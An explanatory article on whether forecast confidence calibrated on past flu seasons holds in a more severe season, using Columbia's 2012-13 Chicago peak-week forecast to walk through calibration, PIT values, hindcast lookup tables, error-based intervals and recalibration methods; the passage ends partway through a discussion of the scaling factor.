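# Forecast confidence calibrated on past seasons when the current outbreak is more severe

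## What does a stated confidence in an outbreak forecast claim?

An epidemic forecast predicts how an outbreak will develop, including when it will peak, how many people will fall ill, and how many will need a hospital bed. Forecasters of seasonal influenza usually attach a probability to such predictions, which they often get by running the model on past seasons and counting how often it was right. But an epidemic can turn out worse than every season in the record, and that count may then be a poor guide to how much to trust the model. A group of American forecasters encountered this problem in the winter of 2012-13 and wrote about it while the season was still under way.

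On 11 January 2013, Jeffrey Shaman's group at Columbia University made its weekly flu forecast for twelve US cities. *Week 1 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch, 2013) gave 90-99% confidence that Chicago's flu season had already peaked in week 50 of 2012, which ended on 15 December. The prediction was wrong.

The forecast placed Chicago's peak in a week that had already passed. A week earlier, Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch (2013) had explained in *Week 52 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* that they still called this a forecast because saying flu has peaked means predicting that it will not climb any higher. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within one week of the actual peak, so a peak in week 49, 50 or 51 would have counted for Chicago.

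The "90-99%" given for Chicago is the range between the lowest and highest of several confidence estimates, not a margin of error. In *Week 49 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season*, Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch (2012) calculated confidence from three sets of past forecasts: those for the city alone, those for its region and those for all cities in the country. They reported a range because their model had done well in some cities and badly in others, and they could not tell whether some cities really are easier to predict or whether each city had too few years of data. A forecaster who is 90% confident expects to be wrong one time in ten, which is ten times as often as one who is 99% confident.

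The past forecasts were hindcasts, also called retrospective forecasts. Forecasters make a hindcast after a season has ended, giving the model only the data up to a chosen week, whereas they make a real-time forecast while the season is still running. For both, Shaman's group ran its model many times from different starting conditions, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. The group predicted the peak week that came up most often in the ensemble and used how closely the runs agreed as a clue to the prediction's reliability. Lead time, the number of weeks between the forecast and the event, also mattered. In late November, when New York's peak appeared to be six weeks away, confidence for the city was only 40-50% based on the city and regional records.

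Taken literally, the Chicago figure meant that when the runs had agreed about this well in hindcasts, the predicted peak had been right to within a week 90-99% of the time. Anyone planning hospital staffing would read it as a claim about Chicago that January. Shaman (2016), in *Forecasting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, expressed the hope that connects the two readings, which is that forecasts judged 80% likely to be correct should turn out correct 80% of the time.

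### Calibration, and why one miss proves little

The technical name for that hope is calibration. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecasting method calibrated if events to which it assigns probability p occur with relative frequency p. As a formula:

$$P(\text{the event happens} \mid \text{the stated probability is } p) = p$$

This is a property of many forecasts taken together. One forecast is right or wrong, and neither result is a frequency of 90%.

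Suppose a forecaster makes ten independent predictions, each with an accurate stated confidence of 90%. The chance that all ten come true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance of exactly one miss is about 39%, which makes it the most likely result. The chance of two or more misses is about 26%, and the chance of four or more is about 1%. One miss in ten is therefore consistent with a 90% claim. But a forecaster whose real hit rate was 80% would also miss exactly once in ten about 27% of the time, so ten forecasts provide little evidence for or against the claim.

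The assumption that the outcomes are unrelated matters a great deal here. Forecasts for ten cities in one winter share a virus, a model and much of their data, so if one goes wrong, the others may go wrong for the same reason. Because forecasts are so often correlated in this way, *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), a guide by epidemic forecasters, advises against formal tests of calibration in most applied work.

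### Ranges, coverage and sharpness

Shaman's group fixed the width of the target at one week either side and let the probability vary. Many forecasters instead fix the probability and let the width vary, which gives a prediction interval such as "between 3% and 6% of doctor visits, with 90% probability". Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals. Bosse and colleagues distinguish nominal coverage, the share that should fall inside, from empirical coverage, the share that does. If a forecaster's 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes, they are too narrow and the forecaster is overconfident. If they contain 99%, they are too wide.

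For forecasts that spread probability over a whole scale of outcomes, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, give a stricter definition:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\big(F_t^{-1}(p)\big) \to p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here $F_t(x)$ is the probability that the forecast on occasion $t$ gives to an outcome at or below $x$, and $G_t$ is the true distribution of the outcome, which we cannot observe. For p = 0.9, $F_t^{-1}(0.9)$ is the level that the outcome has a 90% chance of staying at or below according to the forecast, and $G_t(F_t^{-1}(0.9))$ is the true chance that it does. The true chance may be 95% on one occasion and 85% on another. The definition requires only that the average approach 90% as the number of forecasts $T$ grows, and likewise for every other value of p.

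A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. If a forecaster ignores the current season and issues the same distribution every autumn, built from all the peak weeks on record, the forecasts will be calibrated as long as the future resembles the past, but they won't help tell one winter from the next. They lack sharpness, which means how narrow the forecast ranges are. Gneiting and colleagues simulate a forecaster of this kind alongside an ideal one who uses all the current information. Both are calibrated, but with the figures they chose, the 90% interval of the forecaster who relies on the record alone works out to be about 40% wider. Their rule, which is still the standard one, is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats it and adds that a sharp forecast without calibration is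 not trustworthy. A 90-99% chance of a peak within a three-week window is a very sharp forecast, so by this rule its value depends on whether it is calibrated.

### PIT values

The probability integral transform (PIT) value is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one observed, or $F_t(x_t)$ in the notation above. It shows where the outcome fell in the forecast distribution, while a prediction interval shows only whether the outcome fell inside the interval.

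Suppose a forecaster predicts the peak weekly share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, giving a 50% chance that it will be 4% or less, an 80% chance of 5% or less and a 99% chance of 7% or less. If the season peaks at 5%, the PIT value is 0.80, the probability the forecaster gave to a peak of 5% or less. If it peaks at 7%, the value is 0.99, which means the forecaster gave only a 1% chance of a higher peak. A single value of 0.99 doesn't show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated, since a calibrated forecaster will get a value that high about once in a hundred forecasts. Over many forecasts, the values should spread evenly from 0 to 1. If they cluster near 1, the forecasts were too low. If they cluster at both ends, the forecasts were too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the forecasts were too wide.

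Evenly spread PIT values are necessary but not sufficient for good forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues describe an example devised by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts run too high, another's run too low and the third's are too wide. Every forecast is faulty, yet the pooled PIT values are almost perfectly even because the faults cancel.

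A model can be calibrated over its whole record and still be badly overconfident in a severe season. Suppose its 90% claims come true 96% of the time in nine ordinary winters and 36% of the time in one terrible one, with equal numbers of forecasts in each. The average over the ten winters is exactly 90%, but the forecasts were mostly wrong in the winter when people most needed them. Gneiting and colleagues describe a stronger property, complete calibration, which requires calibration in every subsequence of the forecasts, and so in the severe seasons alone if they include enough forecasts.

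### What the forecasters measure

The Chicago forecast was about the peak of a measured curve, and nobody measures flu infections directly. *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, a guide from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes the data used instead. About 4,000 outpatient providers report each week how many of their patients have influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat. Because many other viruses cause the same symptoms, about 300 clinical laboratories report what share of the samples they test contain influenza. Hospitals report new admissions of patients with a positive test, a measure that later forecasters have often used.

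Shaman's group combined the two kinds of outpatient data into a measure it called ILI+, the rate of influenza-like illness multiplied by the share of tested patients who have influenza. If 4,000 of every 100,000 patient visits are for flu-like illness and 30% of tests are positive, ILI+ is 1,200 per 100,000 visits. Multiplying removes most of the illness caused by other viruses. The group took each city's illness rate from Google Flu Trends, which estimated it from internet searches, and the share of positive tests from CDC figures that covered a group of states.

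These numbers can change after a forecast is published. In the last days of 2012, the CDC reported that 13% of tests in Texas and the neighbouring states were positive, based on 68 tests. A week later, it had results from 1,393 tests for that same week, and the figure was 26%. Forecasters usually have the corrected figures when they make a hindcast, but they don't have them in real time.

ILI+ also counts patient visits, so it misses the many people with flu who never see a doctor. CDC's *Chapter 6*, a surveillance manual, estimates that flu caused between 9.4 million and 51 million illnesses and between 4.4 million and 23 million medical visits a season from 2010-11 to 2024-25. To estimate infections from ILI+, the forecasters have to multiply it by a scaling factor, and the right factor depends on what share of infected people see a doctor that year.

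### Three ways for a season to be worse

"A more severe season" can mean that the virus infects more people, that it makes each infected person sicker (virulence in the ordinary sense), or that more of the illness gets reported, perhaps because people with a mild fever see a doctor after hearing alarming news. The invented figures below show a city in an ordinary season and in three worse ones.

| Season | Infections | Share who fall ill | Share of the ill who see a doctor | Flu visits |
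|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10,000 | 40% | 50% | 2,000 |
| More infections | 15,000 | 40% | 50% | 3,000 |
| More illness per infection | 10,000 | 60% | 50% | 3,000 |
| More reporting per illness | 10,000 | 40% | 75% | 3,000 |

Doctors record the same 3,000 visits in each of the three worse seasons. A model can't work out how many people are still left to infect from visits alone, because that number depends on which of the three seasons is under way. In January 2013, Shaman and colleagues defined virulence as the probability that an infected person seeks medical attention. The last two rows of the table have the same virulence under that definition, since the probability is 30% in both.

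A season can break the record on one measure and be ordinary on another, so health agencies use several. PISA, a World Health Organization tool for grading flu epidemics, has four indicators, according to WHO's *Frequently asked questions on PISA*: transmissibility, seriousness of disease, morbidity and mortality, and impact on healthcare capacity. The CDC grades a season on flu-like illness, hospital admissions and deaths, comparing the worst week on each with thresholds from earlier seasons, according to its *2025-2026 United States Flu Season*. By this method, CDC's *Past Flu Season Severity Assessments* rates five of the seasons from 2003-04 to 2024-25 as low, twelve as moderate, four as high and none as very high. For a forecaster, the severity that matters first is the size of the outbreak on the measure being forecast.

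### The assumption underneath

A forecaster who applies a percentage from past seasons to a new one has to assume that the model's errors will be similar this season. In *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021) correct a flu model's probabilities using its earlier probability integral transform (PIT) values. They state that this works only if the new PIT values have a similar distribution, and warn that this may fail in epidemics. For instance, some models underestimate change, so their forecasts are too low while an epidemic is growing and too high while it is shrinking.

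They correct each forecast by the errors made at about the same point in other seasons. This accounts for differences between weeks but still treats the seasons as interchangeable, a condition that statisticians call exchangeability. The Chicago percentage depends on the same condition. The hindcasts behind it came from the seasons 2003-04 to 2011-12, excluding the two affected by the 2009 pandemic, and most of those winters had been mild. The figure of 90-99% was a fair statement about January 2013 only if the model was going wrong about as often, and in much the same ways, as it had in those earlier seasons.

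## How are the percentages worked out from past seasons?

Shaman's group took the 90-99% for Chicago from a table of hit rates. To make the table, the group sorted its hindcasts of seven past winters by how closely the runs agreed and how far away the predicted peak was. Some other forecasters build a range from their past errors, and some use past results to correct a forecast's probabilities directly.

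### The model and its weekly correction

Shaman, Karspeck and colleagues (2013), in *Real-Time Influenza Forecasts during the 2012–2013 Season*, give the fullest account of the system. Its model divides the people of a city into those who can catch flu (susceptible), those who have it and can pass it on (infectious), and those who have recovered and are immune for the time being. Immunity wears off after some years and people become susceptible again, so epidemiologists call this an SIRS model. It consists of two equations:

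$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{N-S-I}{L} - \frac{\beta(t)\,I\,S}{N} - \alpha$$

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta(t)\,I\,S}{N} - \frac{I}{D} + \alpha$$

Here S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infectious people, N is the population, L is how long immunity lasts on average, D is how long a person stays infectious, and α is the small number of infections that travellers bring in. The contact rate β(t) equals R₀(t)/D, where R₀ is the number of people one infectious person would infect if everybody were susceptible. In the model, R₀ is higher when the air is dry, because flu spreads more easily then.

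If we ignore travellers, infections grow as long as R₀ × S/N is above 1, because each case then leads to more than one new case. If R₀ is 1.5, the outbreak peaks when S/N, the susceptible share of the population, has fallen to two-thirds. To predict the peak, a forecaster needs to know how many people are still susceptible, and no surveillance system counts them.

The group estimated that number by starting with many guesses and correcting them every week. Each ensemble had 200 runs, and each run began in autumn with randomly chosen settings, such as the duration of immunity (2 to 10 years), the infectious period (2 to 7 days) and the maximum R₀ (1.3 to 4). When new data came in, the group multiplied the latest ILI+ by the scaling factor to estimate new infections, then used an ensemble adjustment Kalman filter to move all 200 runs towards that estimate.

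A Kalman filter takes a weighted average of the model's estimate and the observation, giving more weight to the more precise one. Suppose the model's runs average 400 new infections per 100,000 people, with a variance of 10,000, and the estimate from the data is 500, with the same variance. Both get equal weight, so the corrected average is 450 and the variance falls to 5,000. The filter also adjusts quantities that nobody observes. If the runs with more infections also tend to have more susceptible people, then raising the estimate of infections raises the estimate of susceptible people too.

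Each correction makes the runs agree more closely, even if they are wrong. After enough weeks the ensemble can become so narrow that new data barely change it, a fault known as filter divergence. The group counteracted this by inflating the ensemble's variance by 2% before each correction. Divergence could also distort the stated confidence, because the group used agreement between runs to measure reliability.

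To make a forecast, the group stopped correcting the runs and let them continue to the end of the season. The prediction was the most common peak week among the 200 runs, and the ensemble spread was the variance of those peak weeks.

The model started every autumn with fresh random settings, so it carried nothing over from one winter to the next. Shaman and colleagues used past seasons to choose the scaling factor and to build the table that converted spread into a percentage. They set the scaling factor to 5 because that value had given roughly the best hindcasts on average. Using the same winters to choose the scaling factor and to count the successes probably makes the hit rates look a little better than they would in a new winter.

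### From ensemble spread to a percentage

For the 2013 paper, the group made hindcasts for 115 cities over seven seasons. It made 39 weekly forecasts per city in each season, and repeated each one with 125 ensembles that had different random settings and starting weeks. That comes to about 3.9 million ensemble forecasts, although they all cover the same seven winters.

Building the table takes four steps:

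1. For each hindcast, record the predicted peak week, the ensemble spread and the lead time.
2. Score the prediction as right if it falls within one week of the peak in the observed ILI+.
3. Group the hindcast with others that had a similar spread and lead time.
4. Calculate the share of each group that was right. This becomes the stated confidence of any new forecast that falls into the group.

*Week 50 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch, 2012) groups forecasts by lead times of 1-3, 4-6, 7-9 and 10 or more weeks, and by steps of 0.25 in the logarithm of the variance. The 2013 paper also has groups for predicted peaks 0-2 or 3-5 weeks in the past. Lead time in these tables means the time to the predicted peak, because nobody knows when the real peak will be at the time of a new forecast.

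The forecast for Dallas that used data up to late November 2012 predicted a peak two weeks ahead, with a variance of 0.25. An ensemble would have that variance if, for example, 150 of its 200 runs peaked in the predicted week, 25 a week earlier and 25 a week later. Shaman and colleagues looked up how often hindcasts with a lead of 1-3 weeks and a similarly small spread had been right, and arrived at a confidence of 50-80%. For Los Angeles, the predicted peak was five weeks away and the variance was between 1.3 and 2, which gave a confidence of only 20-30%.

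The Dallas runs agreed better, but that may have had little to do with the difference between the two cities. In the national table, which combines all cities, hit rates stopped improving once the logarithm of the variance fell below about 2.5 to 3, and both cities were well below that. Going by that table, the difference must have come mainly from lead time.

Lead time also helps explain how a city's percentage could jump while its prediction stayed the same. This table compares the forecasts Shaman and colleagues made on 4 January 2013 with those they made a week later.

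| City | Predicted peak week (both dates) | Confidence on 4 January | Confidence on 11 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Week 1 of 2013 | 35-95% | 80-99% |
| San Francisco | Week 1 of 2013 | 35-60% | 80-99% |
| Chicago | Week 50 of 2012 | 55-95% | 90-99% |
| Atlanta | Week 49 or 50 of 2012 | 80-99% | 5-95% |

For the two Californian cities, the predicted peak week was one week ahead of the latest data on 4 January and level with it on 11 January. In the 2013 paper's groups, that moves a forecast from "1-3 weeks ahead" to "0-2 weeks past". Hindcasts that placed the peak in the past had usually been right, whatever their spread, because by then the peak is normally visible in the data. Chicago's predicted peak went from two weeks in the past to three, which moves its forecast from "0-2 weeks past" to "3-5 weeks past". The spread may have changed as well, but some of the rise from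 55-95% to 90-99% could be because a week had gone by. The lookup doesn't account for whether flu in the city is still rising, and on 4 January the group had already noted that Chicago's latest week was its highest so far.

### Why one forecast had several percentages

The city, its region (a census division, or group of neighbouring states) and the country each had a separate table. A forecast for Los Angeles has the same spread and lead time in all three tables, but it is grouped with different hindcasts in each, so the percentages can differ. The 35-95% given for 4 January is the range from the lowest percentage to the highest.

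A city's own table is specific to that city, but it contains only seven winters, and once the group had divided them by spread and lead time, some cells had little data. That might be why Atlanta's confidence ranged from 5% to 95%. The national table has much more data and smoother curves, but the average hit rate of 115 cities could be wrong for any one of them.

Results differed widely between places. According to the Week 50 report, hit rates in the West North Central division, which includes St. Louis, rose clearly at every lead time as spread fell. The model had skill only 1-3 weeks ahead in the Mountain division, but did poorly at that range in the East North Central division, which includes Chicago. In the 2013 paper, Chicago's own hindcasts showed a strong link between spread and accuracy at all lead times, while Seattle's did not. New York's hindcasts had shown such a link in an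 earlier study that used flu-like illness alone, but it disappeared when the group switched to ILI+.

Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch (2012) predicted in *Week 51 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* that influenza in New York would peak in week 51 or 52, with a confidence of 20-99%. A hospital manager could do very little with a range that wide, but it showed that the confidence depended on which past forecasts were treated as comparable. Quoting only the national figure would have looked tidier but hidden this problem.

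The percentages also applied to only one version of the model, which used a scaling factor of 5. When the group tried other factors in January, it had no matching hindcasts, so it reused those percentages, which it called "highly speculative".

### Counting how long a forecast has stayed the same

Shaman and Kandula (2015), in *Improved Discrimination of Influenza Forecast Accuracy Using Consecutive Predictions*, added a third column to the lookup for the "streak", the number of consecutive weeks a forecast has gone unchanged. They reasoned that a forecast that has stayed the same for six weeks may be more reliable than one that changes every week. They counted a forecast as unchanged if its predicted peak week moved by no more than one week or its predicted peak size by no more than 25%.

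The researchers made hindcasts (forecasts of past seasons) for 95 cities and 50 states over ten seasons, pairing each of four versions of the infection model with each of four methods for correcting it. Then they sorted the results by lead time, variance and streak. For example, forecasts with a lead of 1-3 weeks, a logarithm of variance between 0.5 and 1 and a streak of six weeks had a confidence of about 60%, and about 60% of such forecasts were right in testing.

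One way to judge a table like this is to compare the confidence it assigned to forecasts that turned out right with the confidence it assigned to those that turned out wrong. These are the averages for peak week:

| Forecasts included | Streak used? | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 63.3% | 33.2% |
| All | Yes | 64.6% | 32.0% |
| Only those before the peak | No | 33.5% | 24.9% |
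| Only those before the peak | Yes | 34.3% | 24.6% |

The streak helps only slightly. The last two rows matter more. Before the peak, when a prediction is most useful, right and wrong forecasts differed in confidence by less than ten percentage points on average. For the size of the peak, the difference was under four points. Most of the table's apparent ability to separate right forecasts from wrong ones comes from the weeks after the peak, when the task is to recognise that the peak has happened.

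A streak is also weaker evidence than it looks, because six forecasts in a row for one city use the same model and mostly the same data. Shaman and Kandula acknowledge that successive forecasts are not independent. They account for this in their table by counting how often long streaks were right in past seasons, which works if long streaks are right about as often in the new season.

### Testing on a season left out

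A forecaster needs to test the table on forecasts that weren't used to build it. If the forecaster checks it against the same hindcasts, the percentages will match the hit rates perfectly, because they were calculated from those hit rates. Shaman and Kandula used tenfold cross-validation: they built the table from 90% of the forecasts, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this until every forecast had been in the test set once.

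They describe the tenths as shares of the forecasts and don't say that each tenth is a whole season. If the tenths cut across seasons, the table used to test a Boston forecast would already include Providence forecasts from the same winter, and perhaps Boston's own forecast from the week before. A table can do well on that test and still do badly in a winter it has no data from.

Leave-one-season-out testing avoids this by never testing the table on a season used to build it. The forecaster sets aside every forecast from one season, builds the table from the remaining seasons, applies it to the season set aside and records the results. The forecaster repeats this for each season, so ten seasons give ten tests.

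When the worst winter in the record is the one left out, all the percentages come from milder winters, which is very close to the forecaster's position in a record-breaking season. But this happens only once, and if the forecaster publishes only the average over all the seasons, readers may not see a bad result in the worst one.

Leaving out one season still lets the forecaster use later winters to set the confidence for an earlier one, which is impossible in real time. Yamana, Kandula and Shaman (2017) used a stricter test in *Individual versus superensemble forecasts of seasonal influenza outbreaks in the United States*. They combined 21 flu forecasting methods in a weighted average and calculated the weights for each season from earlier seasons only. Their 90% and 95% intervals for the week and size of the peak contained about the right share of outcomes, but their 95% and 99% intervals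 for the total amount of flu in a season were too narrow. This stricter test leaves very little history for the first seasons, which is one reason forecasters with short records often prefer to leave out one season at a time.

### Ranges built from past errors

For a quantity like the height of the peak, the simplest way to produce a prediction interval is to collect the errors of past forecasts and add them to the new forecast.

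Suppose a forecaster has 19 hindcasts of the peak share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, all made at the same lead time. For each one, the forecaster subtracts the prediction from the observed peak, so a positive error means the season was worse than predicted. In order, the errors in percentage points are:

−1.2, −0.9, −0.7, −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.9

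The new forecast is a peak of 4%. Adding the smallest and largest errors gives a range from 2.8% to 5.9%. To find the probability to attach to it, imagine putting the new error, once it is known, in order with the 19 old ones. If the errors are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It falls outside the old errors only if it comes first or last, which has a chance of 2 in 20, so this is a 90% range. In general, when a forecaster has n past errors and forms a range from the j-th smallest to the k-th smallest, the probability that the new error falls inside is:

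$$\frac{k-j}{n+1}$$

The 5th and 15th errors therefore give a 50% range, from 3.5% to 4.6%. The forecaster doesn't need to know how the model works or the shape of the error distribution. The calculation assumes only that the errors from past seasons and the current one are exchangeable.

One choice left to the forecaster is whether to make the range symmetric. In the example, the largest misses were on the high side, so the range extends 1.9 points above the forecast but only 1.2 below. A symmetric 90% range would ignore whether each error was high or low and use the 18th smallest of the 19 error sizes, which is 1.3 points, giving a range of 2.7% to 5.3%. Both ranges have the same nominal coverage, but the symmetric one leaves out values between 5.3% and 5.9%, where the worst season in the record would have landed.

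The documentation page epipredict's *layer residual quantiles* describes a function that builds ranges from a model's residuals, which are the differences between the model's fitted values and the data. Epipredict is a forecasting package from Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group. The function makes the range symmetric unless the user turns this off, and it can calculate separate ranges for separate places. A model usually fits the data that trained it more closely than it predicts new data, so errors from hindcasts of seasons left out of the training are a safer basis for the ranges.

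Another choice is whether to record errors in percentage points or as a share of the prediction. Suppose all 19 hindcasts predicted a peak near 4%, and the new forecast is for 8%. Adding the old errors directly to the new forecast gives a 90% range of 6.8% to 9.9%. If errors grow in proportion to the outbreak, they double, and the range is 5.6% to 11.8%. We can't tell from the record which range is right, because it contains no forecasts near 8%.

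*Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) uses recent forecast errors to set a range around each forecast of COVID-19 deaths in a US county. Its method, called the maximum-absolute-error prediction interval, takes the county's forecast errors over the previous five days, normalises them so that days with different death counts are comparable, and uses the largest one as the margin on either side of the new forecast. If the largest recent error was 5% and the forecast is 1,000 cumulative deaths, the range is 950 to 1,050.

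If the five old errors and the new one are exchangeable, the new one has a 1 in 6 chance of being the largest, so the range should contain the outcome at least five times in six, or about 83% of the time. *Seven Principles for Rapid-Response Data Science* (2021), which looks back on the project, puts the theoretical coverage at around 80% and reports that the observed death counts roughly confirmed it. It also states that errors must be exchangeable across days. This condition is much easier to meet than exchangeability across winters, because nearby days usually resemble each other more than different flu seasons do. However, five days of errors can't support a confidence much above 80%, and the method needs outcomes to arrive daily. A season has only one peak, so errors in peak predictions have to come from other seasons.

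### Correcting the probabilities themselves

Many flu forecasters now publish a whole distribution, with a probability for every possible peak week or level of illness. Rumack and colleagues use past PIT values to correct such a distribution. If F(y) is the probability that the original forecast gives to outcomes at or below y, the corrected probability is:

$$F^*(y) = G(F(y))$$

G(p) is the share of past PIT values at or below p. If a forecaster is calibrated, PIT values are evenly spread, so G(p) equals p and the formula changes nothing.

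Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the peak will be 5% of doctor visits or less. In past seasons, only 65% of this forecaster's PIT values were at or below 0.80, so outcomes have landed in the top fifth of the forecasts 35% of the time. The formula replaces 80% with 65%. Doing the same at other points, with invented values of G, gives:

| Peak share of doctor visits | Original probability of this peak or lower | Corrected probability |
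|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% | 40% |
| 5% | 80% | 65% |
| 7% | 99% | 90% |

The correction raises the chance of a peak above 7% from 1% to 10%, which a hospital would want to know. But the formula can't give any probability to outcomes that the original forecast ruled out. If the forecaster gave no chance to a peak above 8%, then F(8%) is 1, G(1) is also 1, and the corrected forecast still gives it no chance.

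In practice nobody knows G exactly, so Rumack and colleagues estimate it in three ways and combine the results:

- The first estimate uses the observed PIT values directly, with a smooth curve through them. It can take any shape, but it is unreliable when there are few values.
- The second fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with only two parameters. It copes better with little data and can represent forecasts that are too narrow, too wide, too high or too low. It tends to go wrong at the extreme ends, where its density is nearly always either zero or infinite.
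- The third makes no correction at all. Including it limits the damage when the other two have picked up accidents of the record.

They choose the weights that give the highest average log score. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so a very small probability gives a very low score.

The log score also gives a way to predict how much the correction should help. Rumack and colleagues prove that the expected gain is:

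$$\int_0^1 g(p)\,\log g(p)\,dp$$

where g is the density of the PIT values, the slope of G. Suppose outcomes fall in the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of a forecaster's distributions twice as often as they should. Then g is 2 over those two tenths and 0.75 over the rest, and the gain is 0.2 × 2 × log 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 × log 0.75, or about 0.10. This means the corrected forecasts give the actual outcome about 11% more probability, on a typical (geometric) average. If the PIT values are already even, g is 1 everywhere and the gain is zero.

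### What the correction achieved for flu

Rumack and colleagues tested the method on 27 forecasters from the FluSight Network, a group of teams that pooled their forecasts for the CDC's annual flu forecasting challenge. The forecasters had stored hindcasts for nine seasons, from 2010-11 to 2018-19, covering the United States as a whole and ten regions. Each week they forecast the week the season would start, the week it would peak, the height of the peak, and the level of flu-like illness one, two, three and four weeks ahead.

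The test used a nested form of leave-one-season-out. To correct the forecasts for 2014-15, for example, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Set 2014-15 aside. Take each of the other eight seasons in turn and correct its forecasts in all three ways, using PIT values from the remaining seven.
2. Find the weights for the three estimates that give these corrected forecasts the best average log score.
3. Return to 2014-15 and correct its forecasts in all three ways, now using PIT values from all eight other seasons.
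4. Combine the three versions using the weights from step 2.

The nesting keeps 2014-15 out of both the correction and the choice of weights. At each step, the PIT values come only from forecasts made within three weeks of the same point in the season, so a forecast from week 6 is corrected using weeks 3 to 9 of other years. A typical forecast uses 616 values (8 winters × 7 weeks × 11 locations). However, they come from only eight winters, and values from neighbouring weeks and regions in the same winter tend to be correlated.

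For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the correction raised the average log score of almost every forecaster. It also made the PIT values nearly even for all but two of the 27 forecasters, and those two did worse than if they had given every outcome the same probability. The method uses no information about how a forecaster arrives at its probabilities, and it worked for models of infection, purely statistical models and simple baselines.

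The gain was smaller for the network's combined forecast, which averages all 27. Correcting it improved its score about as much as waiting two more days for data. Correcting the average worked better than averaging corrected forecasts, because an average of calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated itself. *Comparison of combination methods to create calibrated ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza* (2023) found a similar result with a related method, using a beta curve to correct combined flu forecasts for the seasons from 2016-17 to 2018-19. The corrected forecasts scored better than plain averages at every lead time of one week or more, though they were still slightly low.

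Results for the start of the season, the peak week and the peak height were weaker. The correction raised the average score across all forecasters but helped only about three-quarters of them. Rumack and colleagues attribute this to forecasts made at the end of the season. Once the peak has clearly passed, a forecaster gives nearly all the probability to the week in which it happened, and the PIT value comes out close to 0.5. Many values near 0.5 make the forecasts look too wide, so the method also narrows forecasts made before anyone can be sure of the peak. Those forecasts become more confident when they should have stayed as they were. This matters here because the Chicago forecast was about the peak week.

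The proof that the correction improves the log score applies to the forecasts that supplied the PIT values. For a new season, the gain depends on Rumack and colleagues' condition that the PIT values be distributed as they were before. Using only nearby weeks makes this more plausible, but it matches forecasts by calendar date. If flu peaks in late December after a run of winters that peaked in February, a forecast made at the peak gets a correction learned from forecasts made while flu was still rising. If a forecaster's PIT values were evenly spread in all the training winters, G(p) equals p and the method leaves the new forecast unchanged, however badly that forecaster would do in a winter more severe than any of them.

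## What happened to the percentages in the 2012-13 flu season?

Shaman's group made a forecast for Chicago every Friday from 30 November 2012. Over the first seven forecasts, the predicted peak barely changed, but the stated confidence rose.

| Forecast made | Predicted peak | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Week 49 | 35-80% |
| 7 December | Week 49 | 35-80% |
| 14 December | Week 49 | 55-95% |
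| 21 December | Week 49 or 50 | 55-95% |
| 28 December | Week 50 | 55-95% |
| 4 January | Week 50 | 55-95% |
| 11 January | Week 50 | 90-99% |

Chicago's ILI+ eventually peaked in week 1 of 2013, which ended on 5 January. All seven predictions were at least three weeks early.

On 21 December, Shaman and colleagues described their predictions as fairly stable, and those for Chicago, Atlanta, Dallas and Houston as high-confidence. A week later, they reported that Chicago's figure for week 51 was much higher than week 50's, so the earlier predictions of a week 49 peak were already wrong. Late test results had also raised the week 50 figure by more than 12%. By 4 January, week 52 was the highest so far, and they wrote that the Chicago forecast was not accurate "in spite of the high certainty". The next forecast still put the peak in week 50, with the highest confidence of the season.

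### The diagnosis of 11 January

In their report of 11 January, Shaman and colleagues acknowledged that many of their forecasts had put the peak too early. They thought the runs had come to agree too closely and the model was performing poorly because there was so much flu. They mainly suspected the scaling factor of 5.

In the hindcasts, factors between 4 and 10 had worked best, although 2.5, 15 or 20 suited some winters. Most of the hindcast winters had been mild, but in 2012-13 a larger share of people infected with the H3N2 strain seemed to be seeing a doctor. If so, each recorded case represented fewer infections, and a factor of 5 would overestimate the total.

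Overcounting infections makes the model predict an early peak. In an invented city of 100,000 people, 80,000 are susceptible and the virus has an R₀ of 2, so the outbreak peaks when 50,000 susceptible people are left. If ILI+ is 3,000 per 100,000 visits for three weeks in a row, a factor of 5 gives 15,000 new infections a week. That leaves 35,000 susceptible people, and the outbreak should already be shrinking. A factor of 2.5 gives 7,500 infections a week, which leaves 57,500 susceptible people, and flu should still be rising. The weekly correction can raise the model's estimate of susceptible people to fit the data, but never above the whole population.

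In the 2013 paper, Shaman and colleagues define the scaling factor, γ, as a ratio of two probabilities:

$$\gamma = \frac{P(\text{a person seeks medical attention for any reason})}{P(\text{a person with flu seeks medical attention})}$$

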